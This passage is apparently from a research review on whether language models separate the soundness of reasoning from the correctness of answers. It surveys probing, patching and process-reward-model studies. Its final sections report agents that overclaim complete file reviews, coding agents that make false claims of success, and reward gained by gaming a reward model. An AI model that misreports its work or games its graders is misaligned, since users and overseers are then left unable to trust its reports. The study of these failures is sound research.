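Sun and colleagues also applied probes at ten points during the model's written evaluation, again training them on cases where the verdict was right. When GPT-oss-20B accepted a sound solution, the probes' estimated probability that the solution was sound stayed near 1. When it rejected a flawed one, the estimate stayed near 0. When it accepted a flawed one, the estimate began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

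They interpret the rise as the right answer gradually overriding the model's sense of the reasoning. But if the probes mostly predict the verdict, some rise is inevitable, because these are the solutions the model accepted. The model's states early in the evaluation are more informative, because they already differed between these solutions and the sound ones, even though both groups had right answers that the model would accept.

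### Replacing the answer

Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer itself causes these verdicts. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised each answer by 1, so that Jake's 19 hours would become 20. They then patched the hidden states at the altered answer's tokens into a run on the original text. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect.

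| Model | All layers replaced | Only the layer where the probe worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% |

The verdict depends on the answer. A further analysis that included the larger Qwen3-235B found changes in 40 to 67 per cent of cases for every kind of flaw, with no reliable difference between kinds.

It is harder to tell whether a right answer stops the model from noticing a flaw. Replacing (patching) the answer's states at every layer is almost the same as writing a wrong answer in the solution, and any competent grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, even if it has noticed nothing else wrong. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a circular "simplification" of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 and should have been 21,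 but it didn't object to the circularity.

Sun and colleagues report that after patching, the models traced the steps more often and endorsed flawed work less often. But they counted the rejection over the coefficient as a strict rejection of the flaw, so their total includes some cases in which the model only noticed the wrong answer. Counting how often the models named the *original* flaw before and after patching would settle the question.

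### Models trained to score steps

Process reward models ought to do better, since their developers train them to score each step. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that grades whole solutions. For the two process reward models that give each step a numerical score, they counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Ma and colleagues used to label steps, rejected 93.8 per cent of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8 per cent of those with right answers. It rejected 91 per cent of circular solutions and 49 per cent of solutions with a missing step. Overall, the other three models rejected fewer of the flawed solutions with right answers, and the lowest rate was 41.6 per cent.

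Models also miss errors that nobody planted. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested process reward models on 521 solutions from ProcessBench that reached the right answer through at least one wrong step. Every model identified fewer than 40 per cent of the errors, except the two they had developed with a new method, which identified 54 and 58 per cent on average.

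The training labels seem to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on different data. The version trained on labels from people identified 38.2 per cent of these errors. Another version identified 3.8 per cent after training on labels that depended on whether a separate model could reach the right answer from each step. The two sets of training problems also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. But a large effect wouldn't be surprising, since the second method can label a bad step as correct when the separate model recovers from it.

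This kind of training can also lead a model meant to judge steps to judge the answer instead. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the process reward models they examined gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. When they compared training data, the model trained on their own continuation-based labels was the best at picking right answers from eight attempts and the model trained on human labels was the worst, but the order reversed for finding the first wrong step.

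Training data also makes process reward models lenient. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the data has more examples of good steps than bad ones, because even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before its first serious error. The models' scores also depend on wording. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, 43 per cent of the reward that a model gained by training against one of these reward models disappeared when its responses were reworded.

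### Whether the flaws are really flaws

A sceptic could reply that many of the "flawed" solutions are fine. The equations in Jake's solution are all true and together imply the answer. Their order is odd, but that arguably doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. Henry's solution skips a subtraction that most readers can do in their heads, and published proofs skip much harder steps. Process soundness requires steps that are complete for the task, so a teacher marking a child's homework might insist on seeing 40 − 15, while a colleague wouldn't need it.

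People seem to share some of this tolerance. In the human study, participants were close to chance accuracy on solutions with a missing step, although they did much better on flawed solutions overall.

The objection matters because the open models failed mostly on these two kinds of flaw, shuffled steps and missing steps. GPT-oss-20B caught about 81 per cent of flaws on average when the solution was circular or used a missing premise, but about 32 per cent when it was shuffled or lacked a step. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 76 and 15 per cent. The commercial models also had most trouble with shuffled and missing steps. Anyone who considers those solutions acceptable will find the models' overall performance much less alarming.

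The grading instructions partly address this objection. One of the six examples is a shuffled solution scored 1, so graders knew how to score such solutions even if they disagreed with the rule. But none of the examples has a missing step, and the description of a 3 requires only that the solution answer the question "accurately and completely", which Henry's arguably does. The shorter prompt for the open models was much clearer. It instructed them to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if the final answer was right, yet Qwen3-4B still accepted 86 per cent of solutions with a missing step.

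The study counted any mark below 3 as a detection, so a grader that found the order slightly confusing could have registered this by giving a 2. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models rarely did. However, the rule misses the important distinction between overlooking a flaw and dismissing it. GPT 5.4 noticed that Jake's solution was out of order and decided that this didn't matter, but the study counts its mark as if it had noticed nothing.

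The solutions that Zhang and colleagues used contain ordinary mistakes, so there is no such dispute about them. However, those results concern process reward models, not general models that reason before giving a verdict.

### Other subjects and a model's own work

Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, where validity is unusually clear. Park, Deng and colleagues ran a comparable test on moral judgments about pictured situations in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). They planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in a model's explanation, and asked 800 people whether it contained an error. People flagged 69 per cent of explanations with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with an omission. They also flagged 16 per cent of explanations with no planted error. Models given the same task also did worst on omissions,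 so missing steps are hard for both people and models to notice outside mathematics too.

Another limitation is that the models graded work that was supposedly a student's. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models judge reasoning they had written themselves, on questions from general, medical and financial tests. In one task, a model wrote a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and then judged the result in a separate prompt. The measure of agreement was

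adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

so 0 means chance and 1 means that the model always recognised what it had written. The average was 0.58 for right answers with wrong explanations and 0.79 for wrong answers with wrong explanations. If chance is one half, as for a yes-or-no question, these correspond to 79 and 90 per cent. The models varied widely on right answers with wrong explanations. The older GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05.

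A right answer again made bad reasoning harder to recognise, even when the model had written that reasoning itself. But low agreement can also occur because a model asked to explain a right answer badly gives a good explanation by mistake and later correctly approves it. The flaws were also written on request, which may make them easier to spot than unintended ones.

Models may be worse at catching their own mistakes than these tests suggest. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, and compared how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

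blind spot = 1 − (success with own error ÷ success with user's error)

The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's success at correcting an error when the error is its own rather than a user's. It averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it succeeded 80 per cent of the time with a user's error and 28.4 per cent with its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models could often correct their own errors but didn't do so unprompted. All of these errors led to wrong answers. Nobody has run the same comparison for errors that leave the answer right, where a model would have even less reason to recheck its reasoning.

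### A partial signal

When the answer was right, all nine models gave full marks to sound solutions more often than to flawed ones, which suggests they had some information about soundness apart from the answer. Even GPT o1, the weakest, withheld full marks from 25.2 per cent of the flawed solutions and from less than 10 per cent of the sound ones. Some of that difference could come from the strange style of the circular solutions, but Qwen3-235B also rejected half of the shuffled ones, which use the same sentences as the originals.

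A model's verdict on the reasoning also depends on the answer, since patching the answer's states can change the verdict while every step stays the same. In Sternberg's terms, the verdict responds to the reasoning when the answer is held fixed, as a measure of process confidence should. But the graders never separately rated their confidence in the answer, so there is no evidence that either judgment can change without the other.

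The answer could affect the model's verdict on the reasoning at more than one stage, as in the dispute over belief bias. With shuffled solutions, the hidden states contain information that is mostly not reflected in the verdict, so the model may detect the disorder but accept the solution anyway. With missing premises, the probes did hardly better than the verdicts, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models fail to detect the gap. Confirming the answer can't fully explain that failure, because the model can't work out the answer from the question alone when a premise is missing.

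## Probing for a separate signal of sound process

Sun and colleagues trained their main probe on cases where the soundness of a solution always agreed with the model's verdict, so the probe could have learned either. A study that looks for a signal of soundness has the same problem with right answers, because sound work usually produces them. No one appears to have run a full study that separates the two in a model's own reasoning, but parts of one exist. It would have seven steps:

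1. Collect reasoning traces that the model wrote itself, on tasks where sound work can still end in a wrong answer.
2. Label each trace for soundness and, independently, for whether its answer is right.
3. Balance the four combinations of sound or flawed work and right or wrong answers.
4. Choose the tokens at which to read the hidden states.
5. Train one probe to predict soundness and another to predict correctness, keeping everything else about them the same.
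6. Test both probes on mismatched cases, using problems that neither has seen.
7. Change the hidden states along each probe's direction and see which of the model's judgments moves.

### A soundness probe that only detects right answers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | 700 | 40 |
| **Flawed process** | 60 | 200 |

A researcher trains a "soundness" probe on these traces, but the probe learns only to tell whether the answer is right. It labels the 760 traces with right answers sound and the other 240 flawed. That is correct for 700 + 200 = 900 traces, so its accuracy is 90 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for calling every trace sound. Its AUROC is 0.86. But it is wrong on all 100 traces where the reasoning is sound and the answer wrong, or the reasoning flawed and the answer right.

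Balancing the four groups removes the advantage of this shortcut. With 40 traces from each group, the same probe would score 50 per cent, no better than guessing. This discards 840 traces. The researcher could instead keep them all and give each group equal weight, but then each sound trace with a wrong answer counts 17.5 times as much as a sound trace with a right one. Both results depend heavily on the 100 mismatched traces, so collecting more of them is worthwhile.

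A probe for sound reasoning is easily confused with a probe for correct answers, as *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* shows. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of each trace. They labelled a trace as an error only if its final answer was wrong, so a trace that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as error-free. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new mathematics problems, and they conclude that models detect their own reasoning errors. The probe may detect bad reasoning, but it could score about as well by detecting only wrong answers.

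### Labelling the traces

Sound reasoning traces on mathematics problems almost never end in wrong answers, so the study needs tasks where the evidence can be wrong. For example, a model could estimate a tank's volume from simulated instrument readings, where an instrument sometimes has a fault the model can't detect. The simulation records the true volume, which is used to check the answer, so people judge only whether the model handled the readings properly.

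The people who label the reasoning for soundness shouldn't know the true volume, because knowing it would bring correctness back into their labels. Yeadon and colleagues had seven models check the same physics solutions while varying the answer presented as correct. When they replaced the true answer with a flawed solution's own wrong answer, the share of these solutions in which the models reported errors fell by 66 percentage points. When they gave a false answer that contradicted an error-free solution, the share rose by 58 points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the model blamed a step inside the reasoning.

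Random labelling mistakes also distort the small groups most. If labellers misjudge the soundness of 5 per cent of the traces with right answers, they will call 35 of the 700 sound ones flawed and correctly identify 57 of the 60 flawed ones. The "flawed but right" group then has 92 traces, of which 38 per cent are sound, and even a perfect soundness probe would seem to do badly on it. In the physics study, the lead author had to settle the labels of 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, compared with 26 of the other 213. That study's labels also marked only false statements, not missing justifications, so a probe trained on them would not learn whether reasoning was complete.

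Even correctness labels can be misleading, because an unfinished answer may be marked wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 61 per cent of a model's answers to grade-school problems were marked correct when the model could write at most 224 tokens. Many of the others were unfinished. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94 per cent of the answers it finished were correct.

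### Where to read the hidden states

A hidden state can only reflect the text up to its own token, so the choice of token limits what a probe can detect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the state at the end of a multiple-choice question, before the options, held almost no information about the model's later confidence, while the state just before the answer held a good deal. In Kumaran's study of Gemma 4, a probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.53 at the end of the question and 0.66 just after the answer.

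The most useful places to probe for soundness are the end of each reasoning step and the token just after the answer. All of these probes should come before any request for a rating, so that they can't detect the model preparing its reply. If the probe works only after the answer, it may be detecting how well the answer fits the question, like the stored confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues traced.

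Reading only the states before the official answer doesn't exclude the answer, because a model often states its conclusion earlier. Kirin first read everything before the line marked "FINAL ANSWER", but found that 56 per cent of the responses had already given the correct conclusion by then. In later tests, Kirin read only the first 48 tokens of each response and left out responses that had already stated an answer. Those tokens are suitable for forecasting success, but they come too early for judging the reasoning, because the model hasn't done most of it yet. A study of soundness could instead read each response up to the point where it first states its answer.

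### Difficulty, length and the visible text

Kirin's probes predicted whether an answer would be right, not whether the reasoning was sound, but the controls would be useful for either target. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a *looped* model, which runs the same layers several times (here four) for each token. It answered logic questions that gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. These are the AUROCs for predicting a right answer from different kinds of information, with the token measures and text readers limited to the same 48 tokens:

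| Information | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the tokens | 0.515 |
| Word frequencies in the question and response | 0.641 |
| Length of the question and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.770 |

The hidden states look impressive compared with token probabilities alone, but much less so compared with the difficulty of the question, and a good reader of the text did just as well. However, the reader's AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled responses by the first final answer they gave instead of the last. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities combined with six facts about the question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the gain was not clearly different from zero.

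To rule out difficulty altogether, Kirin compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The probe scored the right response higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so it had picked up more than difficulty. But word frequencies distinguished the right response about as well, in 75 per cent of pairs. Timing seems to explain much of the result. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe favoured the right response in 76 per cent of pairs where the wrong one reached its answer first, but in only 52 per cent of the others. The probe may have been detecting when the model rushed towards a wrong answer. In grade-school mathematics and in another version of the model, the results were consistent with chance.

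A soundness study can make the comparison stricter by pairing a sound trace with a flawed one that gives the same answer to the same question. Neither difficulty nor correctness can then explain a difference in the probe's scores. Length still could, so the researcher should match the traces for length or check that length alone doesn't separate them. A text reader should also try to tell the sound trace from the flawed one in each pair. If it does as well as the probe, the model may still have assessed its work, but the probe's success isn't evidence that it did, because hidden states also carry information about the wording.

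These controls cast doubt on part of what Yuan and colleagues report. From the first reasoning step, their probe predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on word frequencies. They take the gap as evidence that the model has information it conceals. A stronger text-based classifier might have closed the gap, as one did in Kirin's first test. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem, Qwen2.5-3B was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. The probe has probably learned a lot about which problems are hard, since it predicts errors well across problems but is poor at choosing between attempts at the same problem.

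### What probes miss in failed traces

Subhnil and colleagues applied strict baselines to 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To sort the failed traces, they used the continuation value V, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. At each step t they took the highest value at that step or any later one:

V*ₜ = max of Vₛ over all steps s ≥ t

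The problem counted as beyond the model if V* was at most 0.1 before any reasoning. If V* fell to 0.1 or below partway through, the trace was lost at that step. If it never fell that far, the trace was recoverable throughout. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were roughly:

| Kind of failed trace | Share of failed traces | Share the probe rated at least 50% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
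| Beyond the model from the start | 53% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 38% | 81% |
| Recoverable throughout | 9% | 47% |

The probe missed most failures even though its probabilities were well calibrated overall, which is possible because only about 17 per cent of the traces failed.

This "confidence probe", trained on whether the final answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe must beat this classifier by 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, and the confidence probe did not. It would have met that threshold against a logistic regression on the same eleven features, which reached about 0.75 and 0.74.

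As described earlier, their second probe tended to rank lost and recoverable traces in the opposite order from the first. The different labels may not fully explain this, because the probes also differed in which steps they could use, how they weighted those steps and how long they were trained. Comparing a soundness probe with a correctness probe would raise the same doubt unless the two differed only in their labels.

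The results also depend on how researchers divide the data. When Subhnil and colleagues divided traces at random, 97.6 per cent of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace, and the adjusted gap between lost and recoverable missed failures was 8.5 percentage points for the smaller model. The gap was 3.7 points when they kept all traces for a problem in the same set.

They also trained probes to find the step at which a trace was lost. The baseline was a rule that used only the number of steps:

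predicted step = f × (number of steps − 1), rounded

With f = 0.75, for instance, the rule picks step 15 in a trace of 21 steps. For the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the right place in 46.9 per cent of 2,289 traces, and a probe trained for the task did so in 46.3 per cent. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 points under one training scheme but no clear gain under another. For the larger model, the only probe tested scored 43 per cent, and the rule scored 50 per cent.

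Measurement problems may account for some of this. In about half of the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels were noisy too, since each depended on 4 to 16 continuations per point. Two rounds of labelling disagreed about the kind of failure in 84 of 815 traces.

The result is limited evidence about process soundness because a trace can be lost at a valid step and can still succeed after an invalid one. The study also counted a continuation as a success if it reached the right answer by an invalid argument. All the traces sorted by kind of failure had wrong answers, so they included no cases where unsound reasoning reached the right answer. Even if a model had an excellent signal for invalid steps, these probes could still struggle to find the step where the trace was lost. The study does show that probes with a respectable AUROC can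 miss whole classes of failures, and that a claim to have located an error needs a comparison with trace length.

### Why two directions may be one signal

Soundness and correctness probes can both work and point in different directions but still detect the same signal. For example, suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, that are always equal. If one probe uses only h₁ and the other uses only h₂, their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0, but the probes give every trace the same score.

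For probe directions a and b, the correlation between the scores is

aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The correlation equals the cosine similarity if all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount, which they don't in practice. Comparing the probes' scores on mismatched traces is therefore more informative than comparing their angles.

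Two probes can find different directions even when the model stores the information in much the same way, because one probe had a weak signal to learn from. In a separate test of Kirin's looped model, probes ranked finished answers by quality. A probe trained on the first pass through the layers lost 11 to 21 percentage points of accuracy when applied to the fourth. But at two of the three layers tested, a probe trained on the fourth pass did about as well on the first pass as the probe trained on it. The simplest explanation is that the direction was much the same in both passes and the first-pass probe had estimated it badly. A soundness probe could also estimate its direction badly, because soundness labels are noisier than correctness labels.

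The wording of the questions can also make the directions differ. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that a probe for a model's judgment worked less well when "No" or "False" expressed a positive judgment. If a researcher asks "Is the reasoning valid?" and "Is the answer wrong?", the two directions may differ only because "yes" means approval for the first question and disapproval for the second. Researchers should ask each question in both a positive and a negative form.

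Better evidence comes from directions that each predict their own label and not the other. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found this for two properties of moral reasoning, whether a text appealed to rules or consequences and a property called polarity. In a Qwen model, one direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the first property and 0.03 with polarity, while the other had a correlation of 0.02 with the first property and 0.86 with polarity. The same pattern for soundness and correctness would show that the hidden states hold separate information about them, but not whether the model uses that information when it judges its work.

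### The double causal test

To answer it, the researcher changes the hidden states along each direction and asks the model to rate its reasoning and, in a separate run, its answer. Patching can be limited to one direction. Let w be a vector of length 1 along the soundness direction, h the state in a flawed trace, and h′ the state in a sound trace with the same answer. The patched state is

h + [w · (h′ − h)] w

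This copies how far the sound trace lies along w and leaves everything perpendicular to w alone.

Each direction should change its own rating more than the other. Both have to pass, as these invented changes in confidence, in percentage points, show:

| | Direction changed | Process confidence | Result confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two signals** | Soundness | −30 | −5 |
| | Correctness | −6 | −25 |
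| **One signal** | Soundness | −30 | −15 |
| | Correctness | −20 | −10 |

In the lower half, both directions affect a single general impression, and answer confidence is half as sensitive to it as process confidence is. Small changes to a quantity that determines both ratings always move them in about the same ratio, so both directions move process confidence about twice as much as answer confidence. The soundness direction would look selective if it were tested alone. Testing the correctness direction as well shows that it isn't, because that direction also moves process confidence more.

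*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found a crossover between two other functions of a language model. Rotating the hidden states harmed general text prediction much more than changing their length did, but changing their length did more harm to subject-verb agreement. It lowered accuracy on agreement by 20.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for a rotation of matched size.

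The test needs problems like the cubic equation, where a 30-point fall in P(sound) should lower result confidence by only 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points. On problems like those in the physics study, the same fall should lower it by 0.78 × 30, or about 23 points, so a model with two separate signals could look as if it had one.

The closest existing experiment is in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), which used 1,280 valid and invalid syllogisms with conclusions that were true or false in the real world. Without writing any reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted all the valid arguments with true conclusions, but only 61 per cent of those with false ones. It rejected 98 per cent of the invalid arguments with false conclusions and 68 per cent of those with true ones.

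For each judgment they calculated a direction by subtracting the average hidden state before a negative verdict from the average before a positive one. Adding or subtracting the validity direction could reverse the model's verdicts on validity, and the truth direction did the same for truth. But in some of the later layers, each direction also reversed many verdicts of the other kind. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, while the directions for two unrelated concepts had a similarity of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction. So the similarity between validity and truth wasn't just a shared tendency to give a positive reply.

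This looks like a failure of the double test, but the method of calculating the directions may have contributed. The arguments were sorted by the model's verdicts, which were biased towards true conclusions. The accuracy figures imply that about two-thirds of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those it called invalid. A "validity" direction built from these groups will partly reflect whether the conclusions are true. Averaging within groups balanced for true and false conclusions would avoid this.

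Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias by adding a vector for the difference between the two tasks. At the best layer, this lowered a measure of believability's effect on validity verdicts from 0.348 to 0.072, with accuracy almost unchanged. The model therefore had information about validity that it didn't fully use in its biased verdicts. However, the arguments weren't the model's own, so the result concerns its judgment of reasoning in general.

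If the soundness and correctness directions overlap, a researcher can remove the part they share before steering. Kumaran did this in Gemma 4 with directions for verbal confidence and for confidence based on token probabilities, whose cosine similarity was 0.35 to 0.48. Steering with what remained of each direction still changed how often the model withheld its answer. This shows two separate ways to influence the same decision, but a double dissociation would require more than one decision. In Gemma 3 the similarity was about 0.80, and Kumaran judged the directions too entangled to separate this way.

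The test also needs random directions of the same length, to check that not just any disturbance has the same effect. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) used this control on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Steering along a direction that predicted correctness changed the model's commitment to its chosen answer, meaning how probable that answer was, and random directions had much less effect. But pushing towards "correct" made the chosen answer slightly *less* probable, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make the right answer more probable.

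Other researchers have tried to improve models' reasoning by steering along such directions. Kirin chose directions in seven ways, and none consistently raised the success rate. Yuan and colleagues gained at most 4 percentage points, and patching in half of a correct trace's hidden state reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. It may not affect the reasoning, but they didn't test whether it affects the model's judgment of the reasoning, which it could do even if the model can't use it to reason better.

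### When a probe finds nothing

A linear probe can also fail even when the information is present. Suppose a question gives a distance of either 15 or 20 miles, and a step in the trace uses one of these numbers. The step is sound if the two numbers match. Let a be +1 if the question gives 15 and −1 if it gives 20, and define b the same way for the step. Then a × b is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. But if all four combinations are equally common, any weighted sum of a and b has the same average for matches as for mismatches, so a linear probe on a and b can't reliably tell them apart. A later layer could easily multiply them. Much of what makes a step sound is a relation like this between two parts of the text.

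Subhnil and colleagues found that a classifier can miss information present in a model's hidden states. They trained one to separate problems the model couldn't solve from problems where its reasoning went wrong at one step. For the larger model, the classifier's AUROC was 0.646 on the hidden states, below the 0.666 of the best baseline that didn't use them. It rose to 0.721 when they first passed the states through a *transcoder*, a fixed network that converts them into a much longer list of values, most of them zero. They also cite a 2026 study by Nadaf in which some vectors steered a model towards the right output even though three decoding methods failed to find the answer in them.

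Small samples are another reason for caution. Even if the test set included all 60 flawed and 700 sound traces with right answers, an uninformative probe would typically have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58, so a weak but real signal would be indistinguishable from chance.

A more powerful probe might find a signal that a linear one misses, but it could also compute whether the reasoning is sound from hidden states that only record the text. Its success would then be weak evidence that the model had made that judgment. Giving an equally powerful classifier only the text would help distinguish these two cases. The causal test would also help, because changing a judgment that only the probe computes shouldn't affect the model's ratings.

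## Testing what models say about their own work

The causal tests in the last section require access to hidden states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading models, but anyone can ask a model about its work. Researchers have compared models' self-ratings with whether their answers were right, and agents' reports with records of what the agents did. None of these studies asked models to rate their reasoning and their answer separately in all four cases (sound or flawed reasoning, with a right or wrong answer), but they show what such an experiment would have to rule out.

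### Ratings other than confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks, ranging from debugging and mathematical induction to translating proverbs. Each model rated seven things from 1 to 10 in the same reply as its answer. Four concerned competence: how much effort it had put in, how well it had understood the task, how able it was to solve it and how confident it was of being right. The other three were how pleasant the task was, whether it had helped the model's goals and how it had affected the model's self-esteem.

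The best predictor of a wrong answer was usually the model's rating of effort or ability, and rarely its confidence. High effort predicted failure. On the standard tasks, the AUROC of each model's best rating was on average 10.1 percentage points higher than that of confidence for the companies' closed models, and 8.4 points higher for the open ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because confidence was one of the seven ratings and the best of seven can't do worse than any one of them. But effort also improved predictions more than any other rating when the researchers added it to confidence. Effort did best on tasks that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on recall.

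A rating of effort does not measure soundness. Hard problems take more effort and go wrong more often, so across many problems high effort is a sign of wrong answers, though on a single problem it may be a sign of a better method. For example, measuring each side of the square room twice takes more effort than adding up the four sides, but is the better method. A researcher who used low effort as a sign of sound work would favour the careless solution here.

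It is also unclear what "effort expended" means for a model, which does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. The ratings correlated only weakly with reply length. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the rating may mostly reflect how hard the task was for that model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether the ratings come from real self-monitoring, and they compared the ratings only with whether the answers were correct.

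In most of the larger models, ratings of effort, understanding, ability and confidence rose and fell together closely enough for a single statistical factor to account for them. In the smallest models, ratings of pleasantness and self-esteem also belonged to that factor. The models may have one general impression of how the task went. But the things being rated also go together on ordinary tasks, so a model that could tell soundness from correctness might still give ratings of the two that form a single factor.

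### Reports that contradict the record

Researchers can check an agent's report on its own work against a log of its actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this in September, called OverclaimBench. It consists of five jobs that involve reviewing a set of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and asked them to report how they had scoped their reviews. They counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent or one of its subagents (helpers that an agent can start for part of a job).

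In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, its account was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for the GPT-5.6 version called luna. The researchers had also planted defects in the files:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
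|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened, claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened, didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened, admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where defects were harder to find. So a false claim doesn't itself make a review worse, but it leaves the user with no reason to look again.

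These reports concern process soundness fairly directly, since a review that skips files is incomplete whatever it concludes. Yet the reports seem not to have depended on how much the agents read, as agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The rates shouldn't be applied to agents in general, because Smyth and colleagues made the five jobs demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

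False reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after a user objected, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. The work was often partly good. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was about.

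The sample comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, so other users may see different rates. The 69 per cent depends on what users noticed and challenged, and a false claim of success is easy to notice when the work fails in front of the user.

### Why a false report doesn't reveal the signal behind it

An agent might misreport its work because it never registered what had happened. In one such failure of monitoring, a coding agent ran a checking tool but filtered out all of the output except the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", although that line can appear alongside errors.

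Another agent might have the facts available but fail to retrieve them when it writes its report. Smyth and colleagues made sure each set of files would fit within the amount of text the models could process at once, but a model doesn't necessarily use all of that text. Delegation makes the problem worse because the main agent may have only a subagent's summary of the files. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of 100 runs.

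A third possibility is that the agent has accurate information and claims success anyway. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of a finished job when the grader can't tell it from a real one. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts in 93.6 per cent of incomplete runs. Such an agent could have an excellent internal signal of how sound its process was without revealing it in its report.

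Researchers could separate these explanations by stopping an agent just before it writes its report, copying the conversation many times, and asking in each copy whether it had opened a particular file. It would have opened half of the files asked about. If the agent can tell which files it opened but still claims a complete review, the problem is in its reporting. If it can tell only when given a list of its own actions, the problem is in its memory. If it fails even with the list, it can't evaluate the record. Researchers should score the answers with a measure that corrects for a bias toward answering yes, such as d′, because an agent inclined to claim success may say yes to everything.

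The logs in the coding study usually contained enough information to expose the false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the log of the work before it. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked the same model to find any. These results don't show whether the agents had used the information in the logs.

### Two questions about the same piece of work

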